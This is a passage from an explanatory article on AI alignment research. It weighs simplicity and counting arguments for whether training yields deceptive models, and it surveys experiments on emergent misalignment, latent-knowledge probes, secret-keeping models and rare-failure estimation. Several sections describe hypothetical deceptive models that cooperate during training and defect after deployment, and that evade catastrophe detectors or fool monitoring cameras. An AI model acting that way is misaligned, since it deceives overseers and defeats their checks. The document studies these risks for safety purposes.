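He then estimates how many parameters a deceptive model could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A deceptive model with a one-parameter goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's total.

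A deceptive model must understand honesty in order to fake it, so it contains the concept just as an aligned model does. The aligned model needs extra parameters only to use that concept as a goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, each with an address that an efficient code can store in no more than 50 bits on average. If the aligned goal's address is about average length and each bit takes one parameter, a deceptive model saves at most 50 of the network's trillion parameters. He concludes that deceptive models probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

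### Share of capacity or odds

A 50-bit difference is a negligible share of a trillion parameters, but if each bit halves the volume, it changes the odds by a factor of 2^50, about 10^15. The table gives both figures for other differences, assuming one parameter per bit. The 7-bit difference comes from another of Carlsmith's examples, in which the intended goal is at address 12,634 (14 bits) and some long-term goals are at addresses up to 100 (7 bits).

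| Difference in bits | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds if a = 1 | Odds if a = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 in a trillion | 128 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 50 | 50 in a trillion | 1.1 × 10^15 to 1 | 520,000 to 1 |
| 999,999 | 1 in a million | 10^301,000 to 1 | 10^114,000 to 1 |

The relevant column depends on why training would favor simplicity. Carlsmith prefers the explanation that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work, which improves the model's performance. In that case, share of capacity is the right measure, and freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly improve performance. He also considers that training might favor simple functions even when performance is equal, because they have more volume to begin with. The size of the rest of the network would then cancel out of the comparison, and the odds would be the right measure.

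In small classifiers, the probability that training finds a function usually matches the share of parameter space that produces it to within a factor of ten. That is too imprecise to settle odds of 6 to 1, and nobody has checked whether the match holds for goals in a large model. A direct test would be to train many networks on data that two rules fit equally well, lengthen the description of one rule by a known number of bits, and see whether the frequency of that rule falls by a constant factor per bit.

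The odds also assume that both models fit the training data equally well. The formula that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use multiplies any difference in average loss by the number of examples. Fifty bits equal about 35 nats, so with a billion examples, an average loss 3.5 × 10^-8 nats higher would cancel the deceptive model's advantage. If its extra reasoning caused errors that raised its loss by more than that, the aligned model would be favored. Flawed rewards could instead favor the deceptive model, if it exploited them and the aligned model did not.

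One parameter per bit is also only a convention. If the data require precise values for 50 additional parameters, each could add 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ, raising it by 25. With a billion examples and equal loss, the formula gives odds of 10^225 to 1, far higher than 2^50 to 1.

Each extra bit halves a model's odds, so any omitted bits matter, including those needed for deception. Carlsmith notes that a deceptive model may need additional parameters to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect. If those parameters add 60 bits and the deceptive model's goal is 50 bits shorter than the aligned model's, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the aligned model. Hubinger's assumption that the models are equally long apart from their goals therefore has to be accurate to within a few bits.

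Address lengths are just as uncertain. Carlsmith suggests that concepts prominent in training may be easier to turn into goals, which would favor both the intended goal and the pursuit of reward. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, strong selection for simplicity seems to imply that training about gold coins would produce a model with that goal, and he is skeptical of this prediction. Summing over the class of deceptive goals weakens the prediction. In the example with 32,768 deceptive goals, a deceptive model is likely even though each particular goal is unlikely.

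### Later exchanges

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates this path to deception anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on how people use the model and on its inductive biases, which were still unknown. One bias it mentions is that networks learn robust high-level concepts, which could matter because goals expressed in such concepts may extend more easily to the long term.

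*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) compares deceptive models with two other kinds that can also earn the highest reward. Fitness-seekers pursue reward itself, or something closely tied to whether training reinforces them. The other kind has a patchwork of narrow motives that together cover the training tasks. Simplicity favors deceptive models and fitness-seekers over the patchwork because each has a general motive. Counting favors deceptive models over fitness-seekers because many different long-term goals could motivate the deception. Speed favors the patchwork most and deceptive models least. A deceptive model that never acts on its real goal in training might also lose the circuitry for doing so, since it goes unused, and become a reward-seeker.

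The essay does not quantify these biases, but it does describe one way current training differs from guess and check. Many current models finish training without learning certain ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Guess and check would accept any cheating model it drew that met the standard, whether or not an earlier model had tried that way of cheating.

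*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later post, returns to the principle of indifference and uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that a "random goal" is as ambiguous as a "random chord" of a circle until someone specifies how training selects goals. The probability that a random chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle.

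One commenter proposed counting weights instead. Some of the possible weight settings of an enormous transformer would give a superintelligent AI, and the commenter expects only a vanishingly small fraction of those AIs to be friendly. The post's author called this a more reasonable starting point, but compared it to counting all DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of those animals would have legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

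Counting weight settings removes much of the ambiguity in Bertrand's paradox, because a network's starting distribution specifies what "at random" means. But the commenter's fraction is taken over all superintelligent settings, including the many that would fail the training tasks. The posterior odds depend only on the settings that fit the training data, and friendly settings could be a large fraction of those even if they are a tiny fraction of all superintelligent settings.

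## Experiments in which the training data fit two rules

Researchers can compare two behaviors directly by training networks on data that both behaviors fit, then testing the networks on inputs where the behaviors differ. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) also tried to predict how much data a network needs before it switches from a simple rule to a more complex one.

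### The price of a better rule

They treat learning as the problem of sending a message. A sender and a receiver both have the training images, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a predictor p, which takes L(p) bits, and then uses it to encode the labels. A label costs one bit if the predictor gives it a probability of 1/2, and 0.014 bits if the predictor gives it a probability of 0.99. This is a two-part code:

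total cost = L(p) - Σ log2 p(label | image)

If c(p) is the average cost per label, the total for N examples is L(p) + N × c(p). A complex predictor that fits better than a simple one has the lower total once N exceeds

N* = (L_complex - L_simple) / (c_simple - c_complex)

Marty and colleagues tested this formula on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's color matched the label in 75 percent of the images. A predictor that uses the color needs 0.81 bits to encode each label. A predictor that recognizes the digit needs almost no bits per label, but is itself longer. If it is 1,000 bits longer, the switch from color to digit should come at about 1,200 examples.

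In another version, 15 percent of the labels were wrong, and a strip of 32 pixels at the edge of each image showed one of 100 patterns. Half of the patterns meant that red stood for "at least 5", and the other half meant that green did. A network that had memorized all 100 patterns could use the color to predict every label, including the wrong ones. If the network recognizes the digit instead, specifying which labels are wrong takes another 0.61 bits per label. If memorizing the patterns takes 10,000 more bits, the network should switch from the digit to the patterns at about 16,000 examples. More data favors the pattern rule, which resembles a human simulator that can predict the labelers' mistakes.

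To find the actual switching point, Marty and colleagues trained networks on datasets of many sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. The switching point is the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one. They repeated this with different amounts of noise in the color and the labels, and with different numbers of patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. With more noise in the color, networks switched away from it with less data. With more patterns, they needed more data to switch to the pattern rule. Real networks switched gradually, using some of both features near the switching point.

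Marty and colleagues measured L(p) by training the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative, and adding up its extra loss on new examples until it had learned the feature. For example, if the extra loss is 1 bit per label for the first 1,000 examples, 0.3 bits for the next 2,000 and nothing after that, L(p) is 1,600 bits. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features predict which feature a network will use when both are present, but not that an independent measure of description length would make the same prediction. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

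If the two rules fit the data equally well, the formula's denominator is zero, so it predicts no switch. This agrees with the odds that singular learning theory gives for two solutions that fit equally well, where more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler one.

### Short rules that are hard to find

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) studied a family of rules that are short to describe but hard to learn. Each input contains a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in a hidden set of half the positions is odd or even. For d = 18, there are only 48,620 possible sets, so 16 bits can specify the rule, and checking every set against about 30 examples would usually identify it. The table gives the training and test accuracy of a small transformer on this rule, in percent.

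| Training examples | Training / test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training / test accuracy, steps in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 / 53.7 | 81.7 / 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 / 54.9 | 79.2 / 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly without learning the 16-bit rule. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it learned nothing, because more varied data slowed its training. It learned the rule only when Paren also raised the number of steps to 100,000. A two-part code based on the shortest description would have chosen the rule in every row. Gradient descent has to reach a rule by small steps, which is hard for parity because knowing only some of the hidden positions doesn't help to predict the label.

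Paren also gave networks several such features at once. With two features that differed in size and reliability, both the transformer and a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP) learned to use the better one given at least 80,000 examples. The task was harder when one perfectly reliable feature came with five weak ones, each of which matched the label only 60 percent of the time. If the weak features err independently, a majority vote among them is right 68 percent of the time. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted about 99.9 percent of the training labels, but they struggled to use the reliable feature once it had 10 or more bits (14 when the weak features had only 2 bits each). The networks could memorize whatever the weak features did not explain, so training accuracy did not reveal the failure.

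When Paren supplied fresh examples at every step, which makes memorizing impossible, the MLP improved in every case, while the transformer often did worse than with 8,000 examples. The transformers generally handled wrong labels better, and the MLPs learned larger features. This comparison is loose because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. But in both architectures, training could produce a mixture of shortcuts and memorization instead of a perfect rule, even though the rule had a far shorter description.

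### Counting or nesting parentheses

In most of these experiments, one rule fits the labels better than the other. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used training data that both rules fit perfectly. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses. A network could label every training example correctly by checking either that each parenthesis closes properly (nesting) or that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal (counting). The rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which has one of each in the wrong order. They trained the networks without any such strings, then tested them on 1,000.

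All 270 networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. On the test strings, most of them consistently followed one of the two rules. Which rule they followed depended mainly on the number of layers and on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. None of the 90 networks with one layer learned nesting. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on the random seed. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers, but nesting more common in networks with two.

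Penalizing large weights is a standard way to encourage simple solutions, so these results are some evidence against the idea that one of the rules is simpler in itself. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the settings. This makes it harder to predict which of two reporters training would produce, because a ranking measured in one architecture could reverse in another. In two- and three-layer networks, the probability of each rule was often not close to 0 or 1, so training does not always strongly favor one of two rules that fit the data equally well.

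Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay answered the test strings according to the first symbol alone. This rule gives the wrong answer on half of the negative training examples, so the networks could not have been using it on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the rule early, then learned to suppress it on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Networks that had settled on counting often went through a similar phase. A list of rules that fit the training data would not have included this behavior, so comparing the volumes of counting and nesting would have missed it.

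Li and colleagues could partly predict which rule a network would follow from its behavior on ordinary strings. Networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule if they had attention heads (the components that select which positions to read) that singled out the places where nesting broke down. But some of these networks followed the nesting rule more closely when the researchers made all the heads attend evenly to every earlier position, so the heads' selective attention was not what caused the networks to follow the rule. Li and colleagues found a similar predictive pattern in 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions, whose training sentences fit both "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main auxiliary verb".

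### Errors that follow a rule

A reporter's training labels may contradict each other, for example if labelers judge the same kind of evidence differently. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested which answer a language model prefers after training on the right and the wrong one equally often. The main training set contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. The errors were either random or came from one false rule applied to every problem of the same type.

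Krestnikov measured a model's preference for truth by comparing the probability of the right answer with the combined probability of all the wrong answers that the errors could produce. A model with no preference scores 50 percent on this measure. Comparing the right answer with each wrong answer separately would be misleading. A model that reproduces the training frequencies might give 50 percent to the right answer and 5 percent to each of ten wrong answers. The right answer would then be more probable than any wrong one, although the model has no preference for truth.

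The right answer had a share of 59.0 percent against random errors in a model with 86 million parameters. It won 87.4 percent of the usual comparisons with one wrong answer at a time, which would have suggested a much stronger preference. Against a consistent false rule, its share was 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results. When the false answers made up 60 percent of the examples, the model favored the false answer in 72 percent of pairs.

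Krestnikov also varied the length of the false rule directly, by having it add one of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers to part of the calculation. In the 86-million-parameter model, the right answer's share was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent, respectively. It should have risen as the false rule got longer if training favored the answer with the shorter rule. Krestnikov had originally claimed that the preference depended on description length, and withdrew the claim after these results. The right answer's share did depend on whether the model could predict which wrong answer would appear. When one visible digit determined the error, the share fell to between 43 and 45 percent in the larger models.

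These models could learn both rules and divide the probability between them, so the experiment is weak evidence about which reporter training would produce when both fit the labels. It is more relevant to mistakes in the labels. Training partly filtered out random errors but usually kept errors that followed a pattern, the kind a human simulator could predict. The one exception among the consistent false rules was the rule with a single stored number, where the right answer kept a 55.6 percent share.

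### Narrow and general misbehavior

In one case involving large language models, developers did not design the two rules in advance. If a developer fine-tunes a well-behaved model on harmful answers from one domain, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, the model often starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

A model could also fit this data with a narrow solution, which misbehaves only in that domain. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was more stable under perturbations and more efficient, meaning that it lowered the training loss more for a weight change of a given size. Both properties suggest that the general solution has more volume around the starting weights.

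Even a modest difference in stability could mean a large difference in volume. Emergent misalignment occurs even when developers train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. If an adapter has 10,000 parameters, a region that extends 10 percent farther in every direction has about 10^414 times the volume. The general solution, which is the more harmful of the two, was more stable but also had lower loss, so the result does not separate the effect of volume from that of fit. It is still among the closest things to a volume comparison between two behaviors in a large model.

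In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for the narrow solution. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using different schedules for changing the step size during training. A model that learned the narrow solution should have a low training loss and still behave well elsewhere. None of the schedules (29, according to the conference abstract) produced that combination. In most cases, the lower the loss on the narrow data, the more misaligned the model was on other questions. However, changing the schedule is a fairly weak intervention, and Zhang and colleagues note that all the runs may have ended in the same region.

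A simple explanation is that "give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice, but only about money", though some evidence points to other causes. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets made the models more misaligned in general, though the downvoted answers had a larger effect. The upvoted answers don't fit a rule of giving harmful advice, so part of the effect may come from the models losing some of their earlier safety training.

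The starting network also matters. The original model's activations on each test question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. Misalignment spread unevenly, in a pattern that depended partly on what the model had learned earlier, as one would expect if the relevant volume is that of changes to a pretrained network.

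The size of the effect is also hard to measure. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length explained most of an apparent recovery, in which a few good examples seemed to repair models almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for such broad generalization is contested. It pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless control and measures abilities alongside misalignment, so that general damage to a model does not count as bad intent. These problems weaken claims about how misaligned the models become, but they matter less for the comparison of loss and stability, which does not depend on a judge's score for each answer.

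### Alice, Bob and the truth

Testing reporters requires a model that represents the truth but sometimes outputs something else. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, the model learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

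The reporter was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. The researchers trained most of their probes on Alice's questions, using the correct answers as labels. A probe could fit these data perfectly by reporting either what is true or what the model is about to say. The researchers then tested the probes on Bob's questions, where these two rules differ. A probe that reports the model's output repeats Bob's mistakes, just as a human simulator repeats the mistakes of the human it imitates.

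Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. They then expressed the result as a share of the gap in AUROC between a probe trained to give Bob's answers and one trained to give Alice's. The best method recovered 89 percent of this gap on Bob's questions.

They also tested whether training on easy questions carried over to hard ones. For each subject, they ranked the questions by a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition problem. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Averaged across subjects, the best method recovered 75 percent of the gap. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for the probe trained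 on Alice's. Results varied widely between subjects, and on one set of science questions the same method recovered only 40 percent of the gap.

Probes on middle layers usually reported the truth, but some on later layers followed the model's output. One likely reason is that the model had not yet computed Bob's answer in the middle layers, so a weighted sum could find the truth there but not Bob's answer. In the later layers both were available, and the training data did not determine which one the probe would use. The success in the middle layers therefore does not show that training favors truthful probes when both answers are equally accessible. A more powerful reporter could also compute Bob's answer itself.

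Two of the methods needed almost no labels, so in principle they could train on hard questions that nobody has labeled. They looked for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation receive opposite answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained them only on Alice's easy questions, each recovered 54 percent of the gap on Bob's hard ones. Training them on all the questions, including the hard ones, lowered this to 15 percent for one method and 36 percent for the other. The researchers concluded that these methods do not benefit directly from needing no labels.

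Another approach detects when the model is not tracking the truth, without recovering the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of outputs was on a new question. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

### Putting activations into words

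Unlike a probe, which answers only the question it was trained on, ARC's reporter should answer any question about what the predictor represents. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) came closer to this in *LatentQA*. They inserted a language model's activations into a copy of the model, called the decoder, and fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions about the activations in ordinary English.

To get training data, the researchers gave the original model a hidden instruction, such as to behave like a pirate, followed by an unrelated question. Another AI system wrote questions and answers about how a model with that instruction would behave. The dataset had 16,732 items. When asked for facts about a subject, such as which sport an athlete plays, the decoder was on average 32.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes. At identifying a hidden instruction from the activations on the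 user's message, it did 10.8 points better than GPT-4, which could read the message and the reply.

Pan and colleagues also found that if the activations included those for the hidden instruction itself, the decoder could do well in training by recovering the words of the instruction, without learning how the model represented its later behavior. They reduced this problem by sometimes removing those activations. The labels leave another ambiguity because an AI system produced them by describing what the instruction implies. If the original model ignores an instruction, a decoder can still match the label by reporting what the instruction would normally lead to. The researchers had a more capable model write the example conversations partly because the original model did not always follow its instructions.

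Later projects tested methods for finding out what a model knows by training models to keep a secret that the researchers already knew. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built a model that gives hints about a secret word but never states it. Methods that examined its activations and methods that used only its text could both find the word. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective techniques in all settings used only the models' text, without access to their internal state.

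*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model, rather than a separate decoder, to disclose what the main personality leaves out. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive, which would leave more than a fifth undetected.

All of these scores depend on an answer key. Mallen and colleagues knew the correct sums, and Cywiński and colleagues chose the secrets. The researchers had the answers even to the "hard" questions. A human simulator that imitated Bob would fail the quirky-model test, but one that imitated the researchers would get a perfect score. This second simulator would differ from a truthful reporter only on questions that the researchers would get wrong, and no experiment of this kind can include those questions, because nobody could mark the answers.

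## Can a probability replace the demand that every consistent model be safe?

If nobody can mark a reporter's answers to the hardest questions, a developer might instead try to calculate how likely training is to produce a bad reporter. Under guess and check, this probability is the bad functions' share of the consistent volume. If B is again the set of consistent functions that would behave badly, the share is

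β = (sum of P(f) over all f in B) / P(S)

Training does not find functions exactly in proportion to their volume, so this share needs a correction. If training ends in B r times as often as guess and check does, then

probability of a bad model = r × β

In the MNIST experiment by Mingard and colleagues, r was nearly 60 for the less common functions taken together. A factor of 60 hardly matters if β is 10^-30. But with the same β, even one bad run in ten million would mean r is about 10^23. The table lists what a developer would need to know to use the formula.

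| Needed | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| A definition of bad behavior | Clear only where the researchers already know the right answers |
| Volume of everything that fits, P(S) | Up to 32 images by guess and check, and up to 600 in networks with binary weights |
| Volume of the bad functions | Inaccurate networks in the same small experiments, but no reporters or deceptive models |
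| The correction r | Common functions in small classifiers, but no specific rare function |
| The distribution of changes, for a fine-tuned model | No equivalent of these volumes for a large language model |

Showing that β is small requires an upper bound on the volume of the bad functions and a lower bound on P(S). The theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues can supply the lower bound if a small enough network computes a function that fits the training data. The upper bound is harder to get, because estimates of local volume are lower bounds in practice and each covers only one neighborhood. The simplicity-bias bound limits the volume of each complex function, but not the combined volume of all of them.

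Uncertainty about the theory matters even more than these gaps. Suppose a developer is 90 percent confident that the truthful reporter is 100 bits shorter than the human simulator, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the simulator is 100 bits shorter. If each extra bit of length halves a model's volume and the labels are perfect, the probability of getting the simulator is about 10^-30 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. The developer's overall probability of a bad outcome is 10 percent. Retraining with new random seeds does not help, because if the simulator is shorter, almost every run will produce it.

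### Why ARC plans for the worst case

ARC deals with this kind of uncertainty through its worst-case requirement that a method work whichever reporter is shorter. Christiano and colleagues worry especially about methods that depend on people outsmarting the AI. These could stop working soon after AI systems surpass people in important areas, and if progress is fast, there may be no time to develop a replacement. Experiments on earlier systems might give no clear warning. For example, a developer could add cameras to the SmartVault until the AI can no longer fool all of them. ARC considers this sensible but does not want to rely on it, because a more capable system might fool the new cameras too.

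The strict standard also has practical advantages. Researchers can check many training methods on paper in the time it takes to test one by experiment. Simple imaginary cases, such as a predictor that works like a Bayes net, make it easy to see how a method fails, and they can represent failures that current models are too weak to show. If a solution that works in the worst case exists, the strict standard narrows the search for it. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that one exists for the reporter problem at about 50 percent.

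Christiano and colleagues describe two hopes they often hear from more optimistic people. One is that reporters trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly, so the counterexamples never arise. The other is that weaker AI systems, whose work people can still check, will help solve the problem before stronger systems arrive. ARC replies that with a worst-case solution, nobody would need to rely on either hope. Even if the search for one failed, experimenters would learn which failures to look for and have alternative methods to try.

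These are good reasons to search for methods this way, but a method with a counterexample may still be safe in practice, because the counterexample may describe a predictor that no developer will train.

### Requirements that no method can meet

Taken literally, a demand that every model consistent with the training data be good would rule out ordinary machine learning. The network that learned addition from 992 problems would fail it, because almost all functions that fit those problems give wrong answers to other addition problems. ARC avoids this by considering only models that training could plausibly produce. But if "plausibly" excludes a function that training would find once in 10^100 runs, the requirement already contains a probability threshold, and the disagreement is partly about where to set it.

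The impossibility theorem by Friedl and colleagues raises a similar difficulty. If feedback on behavior alone can never guarantee an honest agent, anyone who demands a guarantee must reject every method that uses only such feedback, even one that would produce an honest agent almost every time.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has run into limits of this kind in its work on predicting failures. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that causes a catastrophe whenever its input satisfies a long list of logical conditions. Each condition involves three yes-or-no variables and rules out one of their eight combinations. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can always tell whether any input satisfies such a list.

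If someone chose the list at random, however, an input meets each condition with probability 7/8, so we can estimate that it satisfies all 200 with probability (7/8)^200, or about 2.5 × 10^-12. This estimate is exactly right on average over random lists, but it could be far too low for a list that someone chose because many inputs satisfy it. ARC argues that, similarly, even a perfect estimate of how often random networks fail would be a terrible guide to a trained network, because training selected that network. ARC hopes to improve the estimate by using information about how training made that selection.

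*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide its algorithm this well, no analysis of the finished network would work in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms.

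A demand that covers every possible setting of the weights appears too strong, which supports part of the case against worst-case requirements. A demand that covers only the models a known training process produces may be achievable, but how often that process produces a bad model remains an open question.

### Failing models and failing inputs

So far, the probability in question has been the chance that training yields a bad model. ARC's work on rare failures concerns a different probability, the chance that one particular model fails on a random input:

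q(θ) = probability that C(M_θ(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D

M_θ is the model with parameters θ, and D is a distribution of inputs. C is a catastrophe detector, a program that outputs 1 if the model's answer would cause a catastrophe. Two training methods can have the same average failure rate and very different risks:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produce a faulty model | All | 1 in a million |
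| Inputs on which a faulty model fails | 1 in a million | All |
| Average over runs and inputs | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| One run, then a billion uses | About 1,000 failures | Almost always none, but a billion with probability 10^-6 |

A single input would expose a faulty model from the second method, while a thousand inputs would almost certainly miss the fault in a model from the first. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare worst-case behavior will occur when people query a model billions of times a day, and that current safety evaluations ignore the randomness in a model's output. A model can answer the same prompt safely many times before it gives a harmful answer, so x should include the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words.

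The choice of D is crucial because a deceptive model could have a failure rate near zero on every input that resembles a test and a high failure rate after deployment. Whether such a model counts as bad depends on inputs that the developer may not be able to sample.

### Three thousand clean runs

A developer could try to measure the chance of a bad model directly, by training many models and inspecting each one. If a fraction p of runs yields a bad model, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 - p)^n. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs

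0.999^n ≤ 0.05

which requires about 3,000 clean runs. The general rule is about 3/p, so a limit of one in a million takes 3 million runs. A single bad model among them would not end the test, but it would raise the number of runs needed for the 1 in 1,000 limit to about 4,700.

The same arithmetic applies to failures on inputs, but a model can process 3,000 inputs quickly, while training 3,000 models would cost $30 billion if each run cost $10 million. Training 3,000 small models may be affordable, but the result would then apply only to small models. Fine-tuning one pretrained network 3,000 times would also be cheaper, but it would measure only the variation that fine-tuning introduces. If the pretrained network has a fault that fine-tuning does not remove, all 3,000 models will share it.

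The inspection must also be able to detect bad models. If it catches only one in ten, the number of clean runs needed rises to about 30,000. If it never catches one, no number of clean runs is enough. For example, a developer who can check only the questions that humans can answer might train 3,000 human simulators and record 3,000 clean runs.

Even a perfect test with 3,000 runs could not confirm a theoretical estimate like 10^-30, but a single bad model among those runs would be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong.

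### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Sampling random inputs has the same limit when failures are rare enough. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that n samples give almost no information about probabilities well below 1/n. Someone who sees no failures in 10,000 samples cannot tell whether the failure rate is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

Wu and Hilton compared several methods for estimating the probability of a rare failure, using transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random text of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. A failure meant that the model's top prediction was a particular token, which happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the true frequencies with about 4.3 billion samples, then gave each method a computing budget of 65,536 runs of the model.

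One way was importance sampling, applied here to inputs instead of directions in parameter space. Suppose a word that triggers the failure appears in one input in ten million. If the sampler puts the word in one input in ten, each failure it finds counts as a millionth of a failure.

ARC's own approach does not need to find a failing input. Its main version splits the activations for each sample into two uncorrelated parts. It treats these parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token.

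Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other approach because some failing inputs are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, to turn its input into a scrambled code. No feasible search will find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

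Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an activation has to pass nine thresholds in turn, and has a one in ten chance of passing each one after passing those before it, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat ARC's in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied in the two-layer model. ARC's method tends to overestimate, which a safety audit might prefer, so it could do better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily.

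These experiments used small models, but *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also tested modern large ones. Its method uses the model's internal representations to identify partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure, and repeatedly shifts sampling toward them. On safety-related tasks, it estimated the probability of rare failures more efficiently and reliably than direct sampling. Because it samples only from the model itself, it still depends on the failures appearing in those samples.

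For deceptive models, a rough estimate of the failure rate might be enough, because it would only have to distinguish their rate from a harmless model's. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that even a very skilled deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm. A harmless model would fail far less often, since causing a catastrophe usually takes a complicated, deliberate plan.

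This argument works only if the detector has some chance of recognizing each kind of catastrophe. If a deceptive model can identify a kind that the detector never flags, it can cause only that kind, and its measured failure rate will stay at zero. False alarms will also make the measured failure rates of harmless and deceptive models look the same if harmless models trigger the detector more often than deceptive models make mistakes.

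### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reorganized its research around estimating a network's average behavior more efficiently than sampling can. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose the detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the failure rate is 10^-18. Measuring each condition separately takes about 3 million samples, compared with roughly 10^18 to observe the failure itself.

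The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single feature of the input causes all three, they always occur together, and the true rate is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. Analyzing the network could reveal a connection inside it, but detecting a correlation in users' requests requires data on those requests.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such an analysis can always do at least as well as sampling. For any network, there should be a short explanation of its structure, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets an estimator satisfy

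average squared error ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

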